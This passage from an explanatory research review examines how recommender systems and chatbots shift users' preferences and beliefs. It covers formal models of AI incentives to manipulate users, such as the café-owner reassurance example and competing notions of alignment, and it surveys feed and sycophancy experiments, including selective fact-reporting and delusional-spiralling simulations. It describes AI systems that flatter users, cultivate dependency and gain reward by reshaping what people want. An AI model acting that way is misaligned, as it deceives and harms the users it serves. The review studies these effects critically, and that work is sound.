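| 5 | 30 | 30 | 16 |
| 6 | 36 | 39 | 18 |
| 10 | 60 | 75 | 26 |

Over n sessions, the system earns 6n points by asking questions and 12 + 9(n − 3) by giving reassurance. Reassurance earns 6 points fewer over the first three sessions but, because it changes her preference, 3 points more in each later one. The totals are equal after five sessions, and reassurance is ahead from then on. After ten, the developer's dashboard shows a 25 per cent improvement, although by her original preference she has lost more than half the value.

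Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple case in which a user has two possible preferences and the change can't be reversed. If the user's ratings after the change average more in the long run than the system could ever get without changing her, then over a long enough horizon the best policy is to change her. A larger initial loss of score only makes the required horizon longer.

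The theorem describes the best policy, which training may never find. A chatbot trained on single replies has no direct way to discover a plan that produces results in week six. But a company that keeps whichever finished version has the best thirty-day retention favours any change in users that raises retention within that time, even if its engineers trained every version on single replies. According to the paper, it can be hard to tell whether a system optimises only for the short term.

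### Why a shorter horizon helps only in part

A developer could limit the system to planning five sessions ahead. That would remove the incentive to change the café owner, and it would rule out any influence that takes more than five sessions to carry out.

Other kinds of influence raise a system's score at first but lower it later. Suppose a misleading headline scores 9 today but loses the reader's trust, so that every later session scores 3, while an honest headline scores 6 every session. A system optimised over one session picks the misleading headline, but one optimised over three picks the honest headline, because it scores 18 in total rather than 15. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored optimising over longer periods partly to avoid this kind of clickbait.

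However, a longer horizon only reveals harms that eventually lower the score. It would reveal the harm to the disappointed reader, whose ratings drop, but not the harm to the café owner, whose ratings never drop because she no longer wants what she has lost. Short horizons also take away useful abilities. A tutor that plans one lesson ahead can't teach anything that needs ten, so no single horizon is safe for every product.

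### Which preference should keep the score?

The horizon determines how far ahead the system looks. It doesn't determine which preferences should be used to judge the result when the user would judge it differently before and after their preferences changed. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to this question, which they call notions of alignment.

| Notion | How it scores the system's behaviour | Main weakness |
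|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the preference held at that moment | Rewards changing people into easier customers |
| Final reward | Every step by the preference held at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Every step by the preference held at the start | Can lock people in |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one preference chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
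| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Like real-time reward, but forbids any change to how preferences would naturally develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | By the current preference, one step ahead | Permits clickbait and limits ability |
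| ParetoUD | By every preference the person could reach, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time use roughly this objective. It is also the objective that favours reassuring the café owner.

People often know better in hindsight, which is a reason to judge by their final preferences. But doing so lets the system gain from influencing them even sooner. If the café owner looks back after three reassuring sessions and rates each of them 9, they total 27, against 18 for three sessions of questions, so the system gains from changing her within three sessions instead of six. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human ratings resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore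 earn a higher rating by winning the rater over with flattery or an air of authority.

Judging by her initial preference would have protected her, by 60 to 26. But if she had started out wanting reassurance, the same rule would have kept her wanting it. The paper imagines a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user named Charlie while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns when he might otherwise have begun to doubt them. Asking Charlie again later may not help, because by then he may have settled into the patterns and may say he wants more of the same.

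Serving a user's initial preference can also destroy it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant motivates him to become one, and he then finds that he can't stand the life. If the assistant still follows his original preference, it should keep him writing, however miserable he is.

That leaves the preference Derek would have on reflection, which is closest to a considered preference and counts in this scheme as a privileged reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, aims at this kind of preference, meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. If a developer knew the right preference, this objective would be hard to fault in most cases. But nobody can put a user into that ideal state and ask her, so the developer has to guess, and the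 guess involves a view about what is good for her. Derek's problem can also recur, since pursuing what he would want on reflection may turn him into someone who hates it.

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). A policy passes if it scores at least as high as inaction under every preference the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved under any of those preferences without making it worse under another. Suppose the café owner would rate a week without the assistant at 3 by her initial preference. Ten weeks of reassurance then fail the test, because they score 26 and ten weeks without the assistant score 30. Questions score 60 by that preference, but they must also pass under the preference she would have after being reassured, even if the system never reassures her. If she would then prefer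 no assistant to one that argues with her, questions fail as well and the system may do nothing. Doing nothing is the right result for Bob but would be a poor one for the café owner, who asked for the questions.

Inaction is also hard to define, because a social media feed has to show something. Researchers have compared recommender systems with a chronological feed, a random one or no platform at all, and the measured influence depends on which baseline they choose.

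### Which changes are legitimate?

Carroll and colleagues give Bob's case a different story but keep the numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to work out. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. After exercising, she rates nudges at 100 and wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people would nudge Diana even though they would protect Bob. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so a rule based only on the ratings and how they change must treat them alike.

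One objection is that the model leaves out facts that matter, such as the falsehoods behind Bob's new enthusiasm. The paper partly accepts this, but doubts that developers could identify and measure every relevant fact for a product that people use for everything. That seems right as a warning against a universal formula, but a developer could still add the most obvious missing fact, which is whether the person's beliefs have become less accurate.

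We can't solve the problem by forbidding all influence, because education, therapy and honest persuasion also change what people want, and some products are designed to do so. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect cases where society accepts or even demands such changes. Aristotle thought moral education should shape desire through habit. Public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking, on the grounds that addiction and misinformation helped create the wish to smoke.

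Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling such cases from manipulation. As Carroll and colleagues describe the debate, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgement afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objects that a successful manipulator would pass this test, because the manipulation also changes the victim's judgement. He would require people to approve of the nudge both before and after it. The café owner's reassurance passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's.

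A schoolboy who hates reading may not approve of his lessons beforehand, even if he is grateful for them at thirty. Pettigrew makes the approval requirement easier to meet by asking for a person's overall judgement, which gives some weight to what she wants at other times. Diana could then complain about the nudge when she is tired and still agree to it. The schoolboy might still not agree to his lessons, and if we think they are legitimate anyway, it can't be because he consented.

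Some changes may be too large for any test of this kind. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that a decision which transforms a person also transforms the basis on which she could call it rational. Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average over the person's different selves, but the result then depends heavily on the weights. Suppose that the reassured café owner would rate ten sessions of questions at 30 and ten of reassurance at 90. Reassurance has the higher average unless her initial ratings, 60 for questions and 26 for reassurance, get more than about 64 per cent of the weight. A developer cannot work out from the ratings what the weight should be.

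Adaptive preferences are a problem for all these tests. People who can't have something may stop wanting it without choosing to. The term comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. An employee who has learned that asking for a raise gets her nowhere may sincerely say that money doesn't matter to her. If an assistant helps her feel content with her pay, she approves before and after, and her preference hasn't changed. If it urges her to ask for more, it goes against what she says she wants. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship which holds that preferences formed under inequality shouldn't be taken at face value.

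The opposite danger is paternalism. Adapting can be sensible, as when an injured runner learns to love swimming, and an outsider can override almost anyone's preferences by dismissing them as adaptive. A more modest approach is to look at how a change came about. A good business course might change the café owner's wants as much as the flattering assistant did, but by teaching her things she could check and reject. This approach separates much of education from much of flattery without having to decide which of her selves is the real one. It doesn't settle the hard cases, since habits and upbringing shape people without giving them reasons.

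### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran build some of these ideas into a proposal for AI systems. They argue that preferences come in layers (momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values), that all the layers change over time, and that people form their preferences partly by interacting with things, including AI systems. They conclude that influence is unavoidable and needs to be governed. Their model extends the DR-MDP by tracking a person's beliefs separately from her preferences. It also separates what the system does from how designers set up the interaction, so a developer can ask whether the trained policy or the interface caused a change.

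The system still tries to improve the user's well-being, but only within five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits how far it may set her momentary wants against her goals and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much she may regret the outcome at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast it may move her preferences away from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids it to add, on average, to the factual errors behind her preferences.
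- Empowerment under uncertainty tells it to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Reflective endorsement has the same defect as final reward. Kanwal and Tran define it by the preference held at the end, so the café owner, happy with her reassurance, does not object. Other constraints have to detect the problem, and epistemic integrity would do so if the assistant left her with an inflated idea of her sales. That constraint improves on looking at ratings alone and would distinguish Bob from Diana. But it covers only factual error, and an assistant could make the café owner dependent on praise without telling her anything false.

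Bounded influence is the most direct attempt to limit preference shift. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. The influence at time t is:

Influence(t) = distance between the average θ at time t under π and the average θ at time t under π₀

The proposal limits how much a policy may change what a person wants at any one step, and sets a budget B for the total change over all steps. The budget measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a limit tight enough to stop a flatterer could also stop a good teacher. For education, the proposal would compare the system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention, which helps but brings back the problem of choosing a baseline. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline fails where a person's existing course already reflects addiction, discrimination or violence.

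The formula also misses some influence because it uses averages. A political chatbot might be equally likely to push a moderate user to the far left or to the far right. If θ is her position on a scale, the two shifts cancel out, and the formula gives zero influence. Averaging the distances, instead of taking the distance between the averages, would fix this.

Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a first step. They don't set values for the limits, and they report no tests on users. They also review evidence that asking about a preference can alter the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate, so a survey meant to detect a preference shift could produce one. To enforce the influence budget, a developer would have to know how a user's wants would have developed under the baseline, which nobody can observe once that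 person is using the system. Experiments that randomly assign people to different systems can estimate the difference for a group, though changes in opposite directions may again cancel out.

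## Evidence that feeds and chatbots change preferences

Researchers have run several randomised experiments on feeds and chatbots, but most measured changes in behaviour or opinion, which are easier to measure than changes in what people want. Suppose a woman starts using X more each week and comes to think worse of a foreign president. Her preferences have shifted only if she now wants something different, such as more political fights in her feed. The findings are also limited by what the researchers varied. If they instruct a chatbot to flatter people, they can learn what flattery does, but not whether training for engagement produces it.

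### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta employees altered the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users, under an agreement that Meta could not block the results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one of these experiments, which involved 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the researchers gave a lower ranking in the treated users' feeds to all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such posts made up 36 per cent of what treated users saw, against 54 per cent in the control group. Treated users also saw less uncivil language. Yet none of eight political attitudes measurably changed, including belief in false claims and affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party relative to one's own.

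A second experiment replaced the algorithm's ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a research institute at George Washington University, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, but the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

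These are careful null results, but they don't rule out small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could exclude effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A change of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Most effects found in later feed experiments are no larger.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments took the algorithm away from people who had already used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of switching an algorithm on. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users of X to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

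Those who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their opinions on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological feed changed these opinions by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

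Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of this asymmetry. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off doesn't undo its earlier influence. If something similar happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiment could have found no effect even though the algorithm had already shaped users' opinions. However, people who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones, such as a strong desire for control.

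Of this study's results, the followed accounts come closest to showing that users' wants changed, but someone may keep following an activist either because she wants his posts or because she never gets round to unfollowing him. X is also an imperfect test of optimising for engagement. Its algorithm favoured posts with far more likes and comments, but the researchers note that the effects may also depend on the owner's preferences.

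### Changing what the algorithm promotes

Other researchers have left the algorithm on and changed the order of its posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X with a browser extension in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A language model identified political posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. For seven days, the extension either moved these posts down the feed or added more of them. 1,256 people completed the study.

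Participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Northeastern University reports similar figures, about two degrees each way, from the version published in *Science* in 2025. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could be anywhere from almost nothing to four degrees of added warmth.

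Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, which complicates the common claim that algorithms spread hostility because it is engaging. The re-ranking also had no significant effect on time spent or reposts.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments, which lasted six months. The researchers gave 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives that promoted material such as constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of this, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, so someone who rated her own party 75 and the other 25 would go from a gap of 50 to one of 48.5. The researchers equate this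 with reversing two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States, but that is mostly because polarisation rises slowly.

Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and the result was significant only at the 5 per cent level, so it could be due to chance. There was no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, or support for partisan violence. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so an algorithm that reduces hostility doesn't have to reduce engagement.

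Reducing polarisation may mean losing some user approval. The feed with added news reduced polarisation the most, by 0.044 standard deviations, but it also lowered users' ratings of their experience the most, by 0.068. A company that chose its algorithm by those ratings would reject that feed.

### Slow effects or small ones?

An experiment of a few weeks could easily miss a change that takes years. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X researchers works, suggests that political identities may shift much more slowly than opinions on current issues. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's core values form early in life and that a society's values change as new generations replace older ones, which takes far longer than any feed experiment has lasted.

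Changing one person's feed also doesn't change her friends' feeds or give politicians and journalists a reason to post differently. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) argues that surveys of individuals can miss effects on public debate as a whole, and finds that chronological feeds make the debate less segregated. Stray and colleagues could also only alter feeds on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones.

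But the effects may be small. In a six-month experiment, Stray and colleagues found a change about the same size as the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. The two teams used different rankings and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that effects build up over time. Politics is also a minor part of most feeds. In 2020 it made up about 7 per cent of what the median US Facebook user saw.

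For an individual's hostility towards the other party, the evidence better supports the explanation that the effects are small. Platforms may still contribute to polarisation, since Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment from 2018 in which polarisation fell when people left Facebook completely.

### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

The chatbot experiments come closer to measuring what users want. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 US adults in total. In the studies that involved conversations, they gave the same version of GPT-4o different instructions, so that the sycophantic chatbot affirmed whatever the user thought and the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. GPT-4o tended to affirm people without being told to, so making it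 neutral required a second pass to remove validating language.

The effect sizes in the table are differences between group averages, in standard deviations.

| Study | People | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | Rated the support they would want from someone close or from an AI | They wanted more emotional support (0.77) and validation (0.64) from people, but about as much practical information from either |
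| 2 | 391 | Discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or neutral chatbot | The sycophantic one gave more emotional support (0.54) and validation (0.73), but no more information |
| 3 | 592 | Did the same, then imagined discussing it with a friend, relative or partner | After the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18) and felt more strongly that they had talked enough (0.26) |
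| 4 | 1,364 | Talked to a chatbot for three weeks, or had none | See below |
| 5 | 500 | Tried three chatbots and chose one | 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one |

In the fourth study, participants used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times. The researchers chose topics where flattery could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

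People usually prefer to take such problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, or 0.20 standard deviations), but they didn't spend less time with other people.

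The weaker preference for friends and family may not mean that participants' preferences changed. Participants said how inclined they were to consult the chatbot they had been using, and people are more inclined to consult a chatbot they find pleasant. The difference also appeared early and then persisted, as we would expect if participants liked the sycophantic chatbot better from the start.

The satisfaction result is harder to explain that way, because it concerns other people. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that an effortlessly understanding chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. With the neutral chatbot, participants felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic one, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction. That analysis is only suggestive,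 because the researchers didn't randomly assign how understood people felt.

It's also possible that the neutral chatbot improved people's satisfaction, rather than the sycophantic one reducing it. The two groups didn't differ in intellectual humility, feeling understood by other people, or rating themselves above average, which were three of the study's four main outcomes. Satisfaction with social interactions was an exploratory measure, so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

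### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots can separate wanting from liking.

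They adjusted how strongly Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model sought a relationship with the user, for instance by expressing emotions, claiming life experiences or showing a personal interest. Instead of giving it written instructions, they found a pattern v in the model's internal activity that went with this behaviour, and added a multiple of it:

New activity = normal activity + λ × v

A positive λ makes the model warmer and a negative one makes it colder. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of five values from −1 to 1 and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

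At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because ratings of the colder versions had risen. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

Wanting increased, however. People with a relationship-seeking chatbot felt on average 6 points sadder when their conversations ended than other participants did, and their sadness grew faster over the month. By the end, they were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial answers. Four weeks of conversation brought no measurable benefit to their emotional or social health.

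The sadness is weak evidence that people came to want the chatbot more. It rose in every group, mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access, and it may be an ordinary reaction to something ending. Participants could also choose to spend some time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Overall, 44 per cent did, but on average people were no more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the colder ones.

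The intention to seek companionship from AI is better evidence, and the clearest sign of a preference shift in any of these studies. It concerns AI companions in general, so it can't just reflect which chatbot was more pleasant. A single conversation also had no significant effect on it a month later. But people don't always act on their intentions, and Kirk and colleagues didn't track whether participants did.

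Over time, 23 per cent of participants became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. The researchers treat this pattern as a sign of dependency, and estimate that it appears in one additional person for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a colder one.

Attachment and interest in future companionship peaked at a warmth level (λ) of about 0.5 and were lower when the chatbot was warmer than that. People also found the chatbot most engaging at about 0.5, so a developer who adjusted warmth to maximise users' ratings could choose the most habit-forming level without meaning to. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28.

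### Writing assistants

A chatbot can also change opinions without forming a relationship with the user. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

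The researchers chose the assistant's bias and measured the change of opinion after one session. The result matters here because writers may treat the assistant's suggestions as help with wording and not notice that they favour one side. Training an assistant to maximise accepted suggestions would not obviously lead it to push one opinion on everyone, but it could lead it to reinforce each user's existing opinion.

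### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The users who protested against GPT-4o's retirement may have been attached to it in the way Kirk and colleagues describe. They complained that its successor was cold, which sounds more like missing a companion than a tool.

But people also protest when a company changes software they rely on, and a warm manner can be useful in itself, for instance to someone who wants to talk through a bad day. A strong preference for GPT-4o also doesn't show that GPT-4o created that preference. In Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study, most people chose the sycophantic chatbot after exchanging only a few messages with each one, so the protesters may have liked GPT-4o's manner from the first day.

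If people liked GPT-4o as a useful product, an equally warm and capable replacement should satisfy them. If they were attached to GPT-4o itself, they would still miss it, perhaps even after they had stopped enjoying it much. The protests can't show which explanation is right, because the protesters were self-selected and nobody measured what they wanted before they used the model. The protests do show that a small group strongly preferred GPT-4o, and OpenAI would have been wrong to dismiss that preference merely because a chatbot might have shaped it.

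### Direction, size and duration

How people change depends on what a system gives them. X's own algorithm made opinions more conservative, while some of the alternative feeds reduced hostility and increased time spent on X. The two chatbot trials both suggest that people became more willing to turn to AI, but researchers decided how the chatbot behaved in both. Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to a chatbot trained for engagement or one trained without it, then measured what they came to want. The link between the training experiments on simulated users and these effects on real people is therefore still an inference.

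The average effects are small. Where researchers reported them in standard deviations, they range from about 0.03 for the alternative feeds to 0.2 for the sycophantic chatbot. The larger effect would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile, a much smaller change than the café owner's complete shift to wanting reassurance. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product. That argument is persuasive for political opinions, because a small shift can decide a close election. It's less clear that a fifth of a point of social satisfaction matters much to anyone, unless the average hides larger losses for some people. Ibrahim and colleagues found no larger effect among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI.

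We know least about how long these changes last. The researchers surveyed people during the experiments or soon after they ended, so a change might have faded within a week or lasted for years. Kirk and colleagues did follow up a month later with people who had had a single conversation, and found no significant effect on their interest in AI companionship. Nobody has done the same for people who talked to a chatbot every weekday for a month, although recontacting them would be much easier than running the trial again.

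## How agreement makes users more certain

The chatbot trials in the last section ran for weeks, but even a single conversation can make people more certain that they are right if the chatbot agrees with them. Someone who feels certain has less reason to ask for the other side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in the Stanford experiments that WTOP News reported on. They first compared 11 language models with human judges, then tested how affirming replies change the people who read them.

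### Eleven models and human judgement

Earlier tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Cheng and colleagues also wanted to detect flattery of the user, which they call social sycophancy. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it flatters her even though it contradicts her.

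The models, which included versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, received 11,587 prompts of three kinds. Another language model then judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | Number | Humans endorsed | Models endorsed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
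| Statements about harmful, deceitful or illegal acts | 6,560 | No figure | 47% |

The Reddit posts came from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human answer explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

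The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than humans did. This looks like the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it probably means 49 percentage points. The 87 per cent in the table depends on the same interpretation.

The human score on the Reddit posts was 0 per cent because the researchers chose only posts where the verdict had gone against the author. Individual readers must have disagreed with some of those verdicts, but the result held up when the researchers used the judgements of online workers instead.

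The rates also leave out replies that took no clear position, which were the majority for two of the three kinds of prompt. The median model took a position on 885 of the requests for advice and 1,432 of the harmful statements. So the 47 per cent endorsement rate for harmful statements comes to roughly one in ten of all replies to them. That is far less than half, but still a lot of encouragement for things like forging a former supervisor's signature.

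### What an affirming reply does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum where voters had blamed the author but GPT-4o had taken the author's side. They read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives over eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic one endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

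The last two columns show the difference that the sycophantic version made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Also varied | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma | 804 | Warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma | 801 | Reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | Nothing | +1.04 | −0.49 |

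In the live chats, people's feeling of being in the right averaged about 5.2 after the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 after the other one. The effect also appeared in their messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received the critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received the affirming one. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

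Neither a warm tone nor a label identifying the reply's writer changed these judgements. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

Participants also rated the quality of the affirming replies 9 to 15 per cent higher, trusted the affirming chatbot 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to return to it with similar questions. A developer who scored the two chatbots on users' reactions would therefore keep the affirming one, even though it made people less willing to apologise.

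The experiments compared affirmation with criticism and had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took a neutral reply as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery raising people's certainty and how much from criticism lowering it. We also don't know whether the people in the live chats were wrong about their quarrels. Some of them probably had no reason to apologise, and for them the critical chatbot gave the worse advice. A group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy doubts that the verdict on sycophancy is complete and is testing how people respond to several levels of it, which should help separate the effects of flattery and criticism.

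### How true facts can mislead

A chatbot can make someone too certain without stating anything false. Suppose the café owner's till keeps coming up short, and she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her barista is stealing. There are ten relevant facts. Five are twice as likely if he is stealing, such as a shortfall on a night when he closed up alone. The other five are twice as likely if he is innocent, such as a shortfall while he was on holiday.

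The sum is easiest in odds. A chance of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9, and each fact doubles or halves them:

New odds = old odds × 2^(facts for) ÷ 2^(facts against)

If the assistant tells her all ten facts, the doublings and halvings cancel out and her estimate stays at 10 per cent. If it mentions only the five that support her suspicion, and she takes them as a fair sample, the odds become 32 to 9, or about 78 per cent. She may then accuse an employee, even though all five facts are true and her arithmetic is correct.

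If she knew that the assistant had mentioned every fact in favour and hidden five against, she could correct for it and return to 10 per cent. But the correction depends on how many facts it hid. With two hidden facts the right answer is 47 per cent, and with eight it is just over 1 per cent. She can't work out the number from a general suspicion that chatbots flatter people.

### A model of delusional spiralling

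Some people have come out of long chatbot conversations convinced of something outlandish, which journalists call "AI psychosis" and researchers call delusional spiralling. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025 and within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tell his story and ask whether selective agreement could do this to someone who reasons perfectly. Their model, built mostly at MIT, concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them true. The user starts out at 50 per cent, and each round goes as follows:

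1. She states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70 per cent sure of an answer, she has a 70 per cent chance of stating it.
2. The chatbot receives two facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the true answer.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. In an impartial reply, it picks one at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
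4. She updates her belief by the laws of probability, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99 per cent sure of the false answer.

Each reply shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 towards one answer or the other, so she becomes 99 per cent sure of the false answer once she has received twelve more misleading replies than accurate ones. With an impartial chatbot this happens in fewer than one conversation in 100. If half the replies are sycophantic and the first two happen to mislead her, her belief in the true answer falls from 50 to 31 per cent, so she will usually state the false answer. The sycophantic replies will then support it, which makes each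 further reply more likely than not to mislead her. If the first two replies are accurate, the same process moves her towards the truth. The simulated users therefore split into two confident groups, although the chatbot favours neither answer.

If every reply is sycophantic, half the users end up sure of the false answer. Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made up facts at random rather than to please the user. It also left some users sure of the false answer, but fewer at every level, so agreement does harm beyond the harm done by the falsehoods.

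They then tested two remedies. The first limited the chatbot to true facts. The second gave the user full knowledge of how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies, so that she could estimate from the conversation how sycophantic hers was and discount what it told her.

| Chatbot | User | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Can make up facts | Unaware of sycophancy | Rise steadily, to half of all conversations |
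| True facts only | Unaware | Fewer, but still above the impartial level when only 10% of replies are sycophantic |
| Can make up facts | Aware | Far fewer, but above the impartial level when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic |
| True facts only | Aware | Fewer than for unaware users, but above the impartial level from 20% sycophantic replies upwards |

A chatbot that states only true facts can still often support a user's false belief. When the user leans towards the false answer, at least one of the two facts available to the chatbot supports that answer 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a fact picked at random.

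Awareness protects users best when the flattery is crude. When about 60 per cent or more of its replies are sycophantic, a chatbot that makes things up agrees so reliably that aware users soon stop believing it, and spirals become rarer. A chatbot that only selects among true facts is harder to detect, and it caused more spirals among aware users than the one that could lie. These users have the same problem as the café owner, because they can know that someone selects the evidence without knowing what is missing.

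### How often does this happen to real people?

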